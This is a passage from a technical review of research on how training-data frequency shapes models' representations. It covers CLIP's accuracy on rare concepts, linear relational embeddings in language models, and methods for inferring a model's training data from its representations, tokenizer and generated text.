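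This is a fair criticism of the name, but CLIP may still be able to recognize new things. The LAION-400M model scored 52% on concepts with no matched pairs, the same as on concepts with 1 to 10. A larger model, ViT-L/14, scored 60% and 59%. The count probably missed some concepts that were in the data, so Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with no matches out of their main plots, though including them didn't change the overall trend. Their list of the rarest concepts also includes the Scottish terrier and the ladle, which suggests that the strict tagger overlooked many images. The high scores could come from such errors, from real generalization, or from both.

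The rest of the training data also matters. On concepts with 1 to 10 matched pairs, the same architecture scored 12% after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. The CC-3M model reached only 39% even on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. Undercounting may exaggerate the difference, but a model can also learn about an unfamiliar bird from photos of thousands of other birds.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that accuracy depends less on class frequency in CLIP than in an ordinary classifier, and less still when CLIP has more training data. One reason is that CLIP compares each photo only with the captions in its current training batch, and in their experiments a batch of 1,024 images covered only about 600 classes. An ordinary ImageNet classifier compares every photo with all 1,000 classes, so the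 common classes are always competing with the rare ones. When the team made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each training step, it became much less biased towards common classes. Subsets of about 100 classes worked best.

More descriptive captions and more varied images within each class also reduced the bias. Besides accuracy, Wen and colleagues measured how tightly the image vectors in each class cluster and how far apart the clusters lie. These measurements don't test whether a concept has its own linear direction.

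### Drawing rare things

Udandarao and colleagues also studied 24 text-to-image models, most of them versions of Stable Diffusion. The models' images received higher aesthetic scores for concepts that were more common in the training data. But an aesthetic score measures how attractive an image is, so an image can score well without showing the right concept. Another automatic score, which measures how well the image fits the prompt, showed the same trend, but it relies on CLIP, which is less reliable for rare concepts.

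Existing human ratings were inconsistent, so the team ran a small test. They used Stable Diffusion to generate portraits of 360 public figures whose names appeared in its training captions. Six volunteers compared the portraits with real photos and judged whether each portrait showed the right person. The portraits' scores rose with the logarithm of how often the name appeared in the captions. This result is more convincing than the automatic scores because one face is presumably about as hard to draw as another.

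The team used generated images of rare and common concepts to search a gallery of real photos. The top result showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the 25 rarest concepts than for 25 common ones, depending on the model. Parashar and colleagues found similar failures in the leading systems of the time. DALL-E 3 couldn't draw a night snake, and GPT-4V couldn't recognize one.

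*How Many Images Does It Take?*, which first appeared as *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), estimated how many training images a generator needs before it can recognizably imitate a person's face or an artist's style, a question relevant to privacy and copyright. For three models, it estimated a threshold between 200 and 600 images. Such thresholds are compatible with a gradual trend, because if different faces become recognizable at different counts, average recognizability across many faces will still rise smoothly.

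### Balancing the training data

If rare concepts suffer from a lack of examples, one remedy is to make the training data more even across concepts. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes how the makers of MetaCLIP, an open recreation of CLIP's training data, matched captions to a list of keywords and resampled the captions so that the keywords occurred at more similar rates.

The results of Udandarao and colleagues suggest that balancing the training data helps. With the ViT-B/16 architecture and 400 million pairs, a model trained on MetaCLIP's data scored 71% on ImageNet, against 67% for one trained on LAION's. On the rare concepts of "Let It Wag!", the scores were 46.5% and 39%, a gain about twice as large. The MetaCLIP model also did slightly better on both tests than one trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. The collections differ in other ways, such as how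 their makers filtered out bad captions, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

Even MetaCLIP's data is far from balanced. Parashar and colleagues found that it allows up to 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search phrases, but the average phrase has only about 1,200 and more than half have fewer than 50. Capping the number of photos of common things doesn't add photos of rare ones. Some phrases also overlap, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", and things appear together in photos, so collecting photos of woodpeckers also collects photos of trees. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing captions doesn't balance what the images show, and proposes also grouping similar images and sampling from those groups.

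Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train only a classifier on balanced data. Parashar and colleagues retrieved an equal number of LAION images for each class, for example 500, and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Combined with the caption-based classifier, it beat the previous best method of this kind with about a ten-thousandth of the training time. Because the image network didn't change, the improvement must come from better directions among the existing vectors. So a linear classifier can extract some information from CLIP's image vectors that zero-shot classification, which relies on the class's name, does not. A low zero-shot score for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept lacks a linear representation.

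### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

It is difficult to collect enough images of every object, and impossible to do so for every combination of objects. CLIP must therefore be able to recognize familiar objects in new combinations. Two studies from 2025 give different impressions of whether it can.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took two standard retrieval tests and kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP did almost as well on these as on familiar combinations. Its success rate followed the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts. By this measure, an image with one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times is as easy as an image with two objects seen 10,000 times each, so one rare object makes an image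 harder even when the other is common. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to represent objects independently of one another.

The combinations may be only partly new, because an image with six objects counts as new if no training example contains all six, even if every pair has appeared together many times. The test was also lenient, because the main results counted CLIP as correct if the right answer was among its top ten.

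Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly pairs of words are associated in LAION-400M's captions. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the most strongly associated pairs than for the 5% with the weakest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must be based on averages, since CLIP is either right or wrong about any single image. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

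An image generator trained on web data may draw strange combinations badly, which would make them harder to recognize. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photos. Accuracy was again lower when the pasted object rarely appears with the main one, with a gap of 10 points and a correlation of 0.75. Training CLIP on edited photos reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photos but made almost no difference on the generated images, so CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

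The effect also appears in larger systems built on CLIP. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, was more accurate when the words in the question and answer were strongly associated in LAION's captions. It also tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often appear together, regardless of what the image showed.

The two studies are compatible, because CLIP can recognize many objects in unfamiliar surroundings, as Wiedemer and colleagues found, and still recognize them less reliably than in familiar ones. Neither study examined CLIP's vectors, so the claim that CLIP represents objects independently is an inference from its accuracy.

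### Variety and linear structure

A network could handle new combinations by adding vectors. If the vector for a red square is the sum of a "red" vector and a "square" vector, and the same holds for every color and shape, the vectors are linearly factored. Ten colors and ten shapes then require only 20 vectors instead of 100. The vector for an unseen combination also follows from those for familiar ones:

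blue square = red square − red circle + blue circle.

This is the same arithmetic as in the king-and-queen example.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested what kind of training data produces this structure. They trained image networks from scratch on simple pictures that varied in two labeled properties, such as the color and identity of a handwritten digit. They left some combinations out of training and tested the networks on those. In one experiment, each property had three values, and the training pictures showed each value in just one combination. Adding more combinations helped, but using up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations hardly did, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones.

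Uselis and colleagues also measured how the vectors changed, using R², the share of the variation in the vectors that adding one vector per property can explain. When the networks were trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations, even a probe trained on every combination identified the properties with less than 80% accuracy. Between about 25% and 75%, such a probe was almost perfect, but the vectors were not yet well approximated by sums of one vector per property. Above 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, the directions for the two properties were nearly at right angles, and on most datasets the networks recognized over 90% of the unseen combinations. A probe can therefore succeed even when a network lacks the additive structure needed for new combinations.

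Uselis and colleagues controlled the training data, so their results are stronger evidence about causes than the correlations from web data, although their pictures were far simpler than web photos. Their results also suggest that some of the apparent benefit of frequency in the log-linear trend may come from variety, because a thing that appears in more captions usually appears in more varied settings too.

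In a later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same team (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) prove that under certain conditions a network that handles all new combinations of properties must have linearly factored vectors, with the directions for different properties at right angles. The proof assumes properties with two values each and a linear classifier that gives exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trains on. Real classifiers meet this last condition only approximately.

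Uselis and colleagues then measured how close existing models come to this ideal. For CLIP, its relative SigLIP and DINO, R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different properties had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with higher R² also recognized unseen combinations more accurately. DINO learns from images without captions, so a network can develop partial linear structure without text. But these comparisons are between models, and the properties were mostly ones such as the size, color and position of objects in computer-made pictures. They didn't count how often the properties occurred in the models' training data, so it remains unknown whether a given model factors common concepts more cleanly than rare ones.

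## Are relations between frequently paired terms encoded more linearly?

Language models tend to encode a factual relation more linearly when its subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. In the main study, average co-occurrence correlated at 0.82 with how reliably a single linear map could change the model's answers. But that study covers only 24 relations and three models, and the link looks weaker in a newer model. The result also depends on how researchers build and score the map.

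### Approximating a model with one matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, developed the method that later studies use. Take the text "Miles Davis plays the", which GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token ("Davis") at an early or middle layer. Let o be the last-layer state at the end of the text, from which the model predicts the next word. Everything the model computes between the two is a function of s and the surrounding text c:

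o = F(s, c).

F runs through many layers and isn't linear. Close to any one point, however, a smooth function is nearly straight. Near the state s₀ of one particular musician,

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀).

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Researchers can calculate it from the model without training a probe.

A good approximation for one musician may be a poor one for another. Hernandez and colleagues therefore calculate J for eight subjects of the relation, each time placing the other seven facts in the prompt as worked examples, and average the results:

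W = mean of Jᵢ,  b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

This W turned out to be too weak. In four relations that the team checked, moving from one subject's state to another's changed the output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. One reason is that the model rescales its hidden states between layers, so W can get the direction of a change right and its size wrong. The team corrected for this by multiplying W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. The finished linear relational embedding (LRE) is

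LRE(s) = βWs + b.

### Reading an answer and changing it

Researchers first test an LRE for faithfulness. They apply the map to a subject they didn't use to build it, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, and check whether the result gives the same next token as the full model. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 43% across relations with β set to 1 and 59% with β set to 2.25.

The causality score comes from running the map backwards. Suppose the goal is to make GPT-J answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The researchers take the output state o′ for a musician whom the model associates with the guitar, Cat Stevens. If one map holds for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves o′ − o = W(s′ − s). The required change to Davis's state is therefore

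Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

They add Δs to the hidden state for "Davis" and let the remaining layers run. GPT-J then writes that Davis plays the guitar "live with his band". An edit counts as a success if the intended object becomes the model's top prediction. (The formula leaves out β because edits worked better when they were larger.)

If W shrinks some direction in the hidden state almost to zero, inverting W magnifies that direction enormously and fills the edit with noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert W only along its strongest directions, 198 of 4,096 for the instrument relation. For the relations they examined layer by layer, the resulting edits worked about as well as replacing Davis's whole state with Stevens's, which is roughly the best such an edit could do.

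Causality scores are usually higher than faithfulness scores, averaging 81% in GPT-J. This is probably because the map must replace all the later layers in the faithfulness test, whereas in the causality test those layers still run normally after the edit.

### Which relations are linear?

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations: 26 factual, 8 commonsense, 6 linguistic and 7 about social biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. They kept only the examples that the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, but it varied widely between relations.

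| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country → largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country → capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Musician → instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Food → country | 26 | 51% | 97% |
| Star → constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company → headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person → mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
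| Company → chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The last row is the most striking, because GPT-J could name the chief executive of every company in that test. None of the other linear methods the team tried did better on it. The least linear relations mostly had people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

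The ranking of relations in GPT-J was similar to the rankings in GPT-2 XL (correlation of 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71). This suggests a shared cause, such as the relations themselves or the models' training text.

The maps can also recover facts that a model fails to state. When a prompt repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," GPT-J almost always copied it and gave the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the subject's hidden state gave the true answer 54% of the time.

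### Comparing linearity with training counts

Merullo and colleagues tested whether training data could explain these differences. They took 25 factual relations from the same dataset and dropped the one linking landmarks to continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They then built LREs for OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J and compared the scores with how often each relation's subjects and objects had appeared together. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion.

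Early checkpoints get many questions wrong, so the team couldn't build its maps only from correct answers, as Hernandez and colleagues had. Maps built from wrong answers worked about as well, so the team could use the same eight examples at every checkpoint. They relied mainly on causality scores, because an undertrained model may give the same answer to every question, and a map that always gives that answer would be perfectly faithful.

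The average co-occurrence of subject and object had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. So linear structure seems to depend more on how often the two terms appear together than on how often either one appears, much as accuracy on factual questions does.

These figures are imprecise, though, because they come from only 24 relations. If each relation is treated as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. But the relations aren't fully independent, because several are about the same countries or people.

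### Thresholds and what they apply to

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear when its causality score is above 0.9. On average, relations reach that score when their terms co-occur more than about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. An earlier abstract of the study, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives 4,400 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this. The GPT-J count is also slightly too high in comparison because it comes from whole documents instead of training sequences.

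The thresholds were the same early and late in training. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the eventual total, were very likely to have high causality scores already. This suggests that a relation can become linear through repeated exposure, without the model having to become more capable in general. However, relations that pass this early must be the most common ones, and they may be easy to encode for other reasons, so relations that pass later provide a better test.

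The study doesn't show how many times OLMo-7B must see a single fact to encode it linearly. The count of 1,000 is an average over all the pairs in a relation, and a few famous pairs can dominate it. If one pair appears 9,100 times and nine others appear 100 times each, the average is 1,000, although nine of the ten pairs are far below it. The causality score also describes the whole relation, since all its pairs share one map.

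A relation can also be linear below the frequency threshold. According to the paper's abstract, linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it. The claim in the conclusion is stronger: relations below a certain frequency will not yield LREs. The abstract's more cautious wording is the better guide, because high scores can appear below the threshold but become dependable only above it.

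### Linearity and accuracy

Models answer questions about frequently paired terms more accurately, so co-occurrence might predict linearity only because it predicts accuracy. The effects of co-occurrence and accuracy are hard to separate. In OLMo-7B, causality had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on prompts containing five worked examples, not far below its correlation with co-occurrence. In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by an average of 11 percentage points or less.

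OLMo-7B's accuracy is far above the causality score for only two of the 24 relations, the star-constellation relation described earlier and the relation between products and the companies that make them. In both cases, the pairs rarely appear together, and the model has apparently learned these facts without encoding them in one consistent linear map. But two relations are little evidence that co-occurrence affects linearity separately from accuracy.

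For the star relation, a model might also get the constellation from the star's name without having learned anything about the star. Many stars have catalog names such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is short for the constellation Cancer. This could explain the high accuracy despite so few joint mentions.

A linear map for a relation is sometimes partly in place before the model answers most of the questions about it correctly. At one point in training, the relation between foods and countries had a causality score of 65% while the model's accuracy was only 42%. Accuracy caught up as training went on.

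Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the outside color of a fruit. The correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42, which could easily be chance with so few relations. Co-occurrence is also a weaker sign of exposure for commonsense knowledge than for facts, so the result doesn't confirm the pattern, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

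### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

Few researchers have followed up on this work. When Lee and colleagues sorted the literature on linear representations by type in September 2026, they listed only the study by Merullo and colleagues as an empirical analysis of when such representations occur.

A month later, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) published the closest thing to a replication, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They built LREs for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the same family, and compared the LREs' faithfulness with counts from the model's training data.

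| Correlation with linearity | Merullo and colleagues (causality) | Rohweder and colleagues (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |

Co-occurrence again correlated with linearity, but less strongly (0.46, compared with 0.82 before). The object's own frequency predicted linearity slightly better (0.57), but the difference is too small to mean much with 28 relations. The drop from 0.82 may be partly due to method. Rohweder and colleagues used a different score and a rank correlation, and they counted exact names anywhere in a document. They also included relations such as first name to gender, for which joint mentions are a poor measure of exposure.

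Another measure correlated with faithfulness more strongly than any of the counts did. Rohweder and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Russia is known for" and used averaged Jacobians, as in an LRE, to estimate which words the subject's hidden state made likely. This readout, which they call an entity lens, contains no information about the relation under test. They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a question about that relation, such as the country's capital. Across relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in some of them a simpler readout did as well or better.

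Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear when its subjects readily evoke their objects, as a city does its country. When they had the model write freely, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities and the father for 11% of people. This explanation is compatible with one based on co-occurrence, because frequent pairing could be why a subject evokes an object. They didn't test whether the lens still predicts faithfulness among relations with similar co-occurrence counts, which would help separate the two explanations.

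Their most relevant evidence comes from a smaller experiment that held the relation and the model's accuracy constant. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city and for which the model answered both questions correctly. Nine came from the original dataset, and the other 13 appear less often in text. The LRE gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 and 5 of the 13, and the results for the largest city were the same. For Morocco and Ivory Coast it gave Paris, and for Kazakhstan it repeated the country's name. We would expect this gap if linear structure is weaker for rare subjects even when the model answers correctly, but with so few countries it could be due to chance.

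### What a low score can hide

A relation can be linearly encoded even if its LRE scores low, because an LRE is only one way of looking for linear structure. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on far more than eight examples per relation to predict the model's stored vector for the answer's first token directly from the subject's hidden state. In tests of three models on T-REx facts that the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of new subjects, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. Some relations that seem non-linear may therefore have linear structure that takes more examples to detect.

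If rare relations need more examples to yield a good map, a method that always uses eight examples would make them look less linear than they are. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't compare common and rare facts, so the size of this bias is unknown. Their probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A map can predict a relation accurately even when edits based on it usually fail. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used similar maps for hierarchical relations, such as dolphins being cetaceans. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the right parent category for 80% of organisms, but edits based on them succeeded only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Studies that use different scores can therefore reach different results for the same relation, and a high causality threshold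 in one model may reflect how well edits work in that model rather than how much data it needs.

Scores can also be too high. Because both LRE tests check only the first token of the answer, a map can succeed on universities by producing "University", which was OLMo-3-7B's answer for 54 of 91 people. In a worse case, Rohweder and colleagues found that two relations with years as answers had perfect faithfulness at first only because the model and the map both began their answers with a blank space. There are so few relations that leaving these two errors uncorrected would have lowered the correlation between the entity lens and faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.42.

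The number of possible answers is another complication. A map that predicts sports has only a handful of possible answers, while one that predicts mothers has nearly a thousand. Relations with few answers tended to be somewhat more faithful, although the trend was weak (0.36). Their answers also tend to be famous and common on the web, and Merullo and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the number of answers from that of co-occurrence.

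Finally, an LRE may not be specific to a single relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps gave the right answer over 70% of the time for a relation they weren't built for. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties that many relations share, such as the country associated with something.

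Rohweder and colleagues found something similar when they combined the offset b from the capital map with the βWs term from the largest-city map. The combined map still gave the capital for 12 of the 22 countries, as many as the original capital map. In this case, the offset seems to determine whether the output is the capital or the largest city, while the matrix supplies information about the country that is useful for both.

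If relations share their matrices, a rare relation could benefit from training text about a common one. For example, a model might need few sentences pairing foods with countries if it has already learned to extract countries from millions of sentences about cities and people. This could explain why some relations are linear despite low counts, and it would mean that a relation's own co-occurrence count leaves out some of the relevant training data. No one has tested whether counts for a family of relations predict linearity better than counts for each relation alone.

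## Can a model's representations reveal how often a term was in its training data?

A model's representations can reveal how often some terms appeared in its training data, but only roughly. Merullo and colleagues estimated frequencies from the quality of a model's LREs. Their estimates for the objects of factual relations were within a factor of ten of the true frequency about 70% of the time, but their estimates of how often two terms appeared together were hardly better than guessing the average. A model's tokenizer and the text it generates are good sources for estimating the broad mix of languages and sources in its training data, but they reveal little about most individual terms.

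### Public weights, private data

Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data, which Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call an "access asymmetry" in *WARP*. If auditors could estimate how often a term appeared in that data, they could judge how much exposure the model had to a subject. Researchers could use the same estimates to predict which relations the model is likely to encode linearly.

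Asking the model questions is simpler, but the answers are hard to convert into counts. Li argues that a model's knowledge depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of documents that state the specific fact in a retrievable form and attach it to the right name. Larger models need fewer such documents, so two models can give the same correct answer even if these counts differ greatly in their training data. Counts from public databases are also a poor substitute for counts from the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of the two counts.

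### Predicting counts from linearity

Merullo and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees, which averages the trees' predictions. Each tree sorts facts into groups with a series of yes/no tests, such as whether a score is above 0.6. It then predicts a fact's count as the average count of the training examples in the same group.

For each fact, such as John Lennon being a lead singer of the Beatles, the basic inputs were the model's log probability for the correct answer and its average accuracy over five trials. The full set added four measures of the relation's LRE: faithfulness, the LRE's log probability for the correct answer, and a looser and a stricter causality score. The stricter score counts an edit only if the intended answer becomes the model's top prediction. One set of forests predicted how often the object ("The Beatles") appeared in the training data, and another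 predicted how often the subject and object appeared together.

The team held out each of the 24 relations in turn and trained the forest on the others, so its training data included neither the held-out relation nor its objects. Objects in the same relation tend to have similar counts, so a forest trained on some countries could otherwise predict another country's count without learning anything about linearity.

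A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so a prediction of 10,000 was correct for any true count from 1,000 to 100,000.

In OLMo-7B, the forest predicted about 70% of objects correctly with the full inputs, roughly 30 percentage points more than with the basic inputs, which did barely better than guessing the average. Averaged on a log scale, its predictions were off by a factor of about 8 with the full inputs and 67 with the basic ones. Scrambling the stricter causality score lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and scrambling the faithfulness measures lowered it by about 5, so the predictions depended mostly on how well edits worked. Log probability may be less useful because a model can be confident in a rare answer when the question leaves few alternatives.

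The forest did much worse on pairs, beating the average-count guess by less than one standard deviation. Yet its average error, a factor of about 7, was slightly smaller than for objects. This is because the pair counts cluster together. Suppose two thirds of all pairs have counts between 50 and 5,000. Guessing 500 every time is then correct for two thirds of them, so a better method can improve only on the remaining third.

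The weak result for pairs is consistent with the strong correlation between co-occurrence and causality scores, because that correlation compares whole relations, whereas the forest has to estimate counts for individual pairs.

### Testing the method on a second model

An auditor would need to train the forest on a model whose training data is public, then apply it to a model whose data is not. Merullo and colleagues simulated this with OLMo-7B and GPT-J, treating each in turn as the model with unknown data. They rescaled the predictions by the ratio of the two models' total training tokens, so an auditor would need to know at least the total for the model being audited.

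| Predictions within a factor of ten | Objects, tested on GPT-J | Objects, tested on OLMo | Pairs, tested on GPT-J | Pairs, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE measures | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log probabilities | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Guessing the average count | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The result for objects in GPT-J is encouraging, because predictions from the LRE measures were more than twice as accurate as guessing the average. In the other direction, the gain was only 8 points, which could be noise because the uncertainties on these scores range from 7 to 17 points. For pairs, the LRE measures improved accuracy by 19 points on GPT-J, which is also within the combined uncertainty, and by 1 point on OLMo.

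The study leaves out a simple alternative, which is to count the terms in an open corpus and rescale the counts. Kandpal's rankings agreed closely across open corpora, so if the hidden data is ordinary web text, such counts may well be more accurate than the forest's predictions. The forest would be more useful if it could detect where a hidden corpus differs from public ones, for instance because the developer removed a subject, but Merullo and colleagues didn't test this.

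### Large errors and their causes

The table shows some predictions for GPT-J from a forest trained on OLMo.

| Subject | Object | Predicted object count | True object count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times |
| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.6 times |
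| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times |

The forest did best on relations similar to those in its training set, such as those involving countries. Its predictions may therefore be based partly on a pattern of scores typical of countries, whose names are nearly all common, instead of on frequency itself. The error on Boötes would seriously mislead an auditor, who would conclude that a rarely mentioned constellation appeared about as often as a major language.

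Diana's name has only one true count, but the prediction is 44 times higher when the subject is William than when it is Harry. The forest infers the object's frequency from inputs that describe how the model handles a particular fact. Averaging the predictions over several subjects might help, but here the average on a log scale is about 870, still 31 times too low.

LRE scores also depend on things other than frequency, which makes it harder to infer frequency from them. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B seems to confuse some people with better-known namesakes. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, their readout of the hidden state ranked a fragment of "whistleblower" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. A map applied to that hidden state could fail even if the actor's name were common. Scoring only the first token adds further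 errors. In the relation between people and their mothers, 61% of the answers share their first token with another answer. In OLMo-3-7B, object frequency accounts for only about a third of the variation in how relations rank on faithfulness.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Tokenizers provide a different kind of evidence. Companies often publish them, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate their costs. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. For example, "th" and "e" become "the". The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in the tokenizer's training text.

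Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this record to estimate the share of each language or type of text. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i, and let cᵢ(p) be how often the pair p occurs in sample text from that category after all earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged the pair m next, m must have been at least as common as every other pair p:

Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p).

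Suppose the text is a mixture of English and code. Pair m occurs 1,000 times per million words of English and 5,000 times per million words of code, while a rival pair occurs 3,000 times in English and 2,000 times in code. If the tokenizer merged m first, at least 40% of the text must have been code. Thousands of merges, each with many rivals, add conditions that narrow the possible shares much further. Some of these conditions conflict because the sample text isn't the original training text, so the method finds the shares that violate them least.

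When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five types of text, such as books, web pages and code, it was about 1.3 points, because these types share more vocabulary than the languages do. The method also needs representative samples. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples to analyze tokenizers trained on web pages increased the typical error about a hundredfold, to 1.7 points.

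The method estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3% for GPT-3.5's. But a tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's. Books made up an estimated 23% of the text used to train the original LLaMA's tokenizer, while Meta reported that they made up 4.5% of the model's training data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. OLMo, the model on which Merullo and colleagues based their work, uses a tokenizer that GPT-NeoX's developers trained on the Pile. For OLMo, the method would therefore describe the Pile rather than the model's own training data.

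Developers could also withhold the order of the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that language models don't need the merge list to run, and that the vocabulary alone reveals less than the list does. To hide the order fully, a developer would also have to renumber the tokens, because token IDs usually follow the merge order.

### From token numbers to single terms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, used those ID numbers to estimate how often individual terms appeared. They trained tokenizers on open corpora and fitted lines, with upper and lower bounds, relating the logarithm of a token's ID to the logarithm of its count. When they applied the bounds from one corpus to another, over 96% of the true counts usually fell within them, but only 60–69% did when the second corpus was Dolma. They estimated that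 3.1% of the text in the Chinese part of the open corpus mC4 was spam, such as pornography and gambling advertisements; the true figure was 2.1%.

GPT-4o's vocabulary includes the name of a Japanese adult film actress as a single Chinese token. Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name received the ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in GPT-4o. The similar ID supports the estimate, though only OpenAI can check it.

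The paper's claim that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello" is less convincing. The two tokens have nearly the same ID, which implies nearly the same count. Most of the difference seems to come from a formula that weights tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. The method also works only for terms that have their own token, which excludes most rare names.

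Rare tokens can also indicate whether a particular source was in the tokenizer's training text. A common string would become a token even without one website's text, but a rare string may become one only because that website repeats it. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, give the example of "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's data that became a token in OpenAI's vocabulary. They trained tokenizers on text from some websites but not others, then tried to tell from the tokenizers which sites they had used. For tokenizers with 200,000 tokens, their best method ranked a site that was in the data above one that wasn't 77% of the time. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 87.5% by giving more weight to rare tokens. When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of the absent sites, their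 method found 37% of the sites that were present.

### Estimating the mixture from a model's text

A model's output also reflects its training mixture. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) estimates that mixture by having a model generate text from neutral prompts, sorting the text into categories with a classifier, and correcting for the classifier's usual mistakes. The estimated and true shares overlapped by 94–95% for six broad categories of data in OLMo-1B and LLaMA-1, but by only 30% for the 87 programming languages in StarCoder's data.

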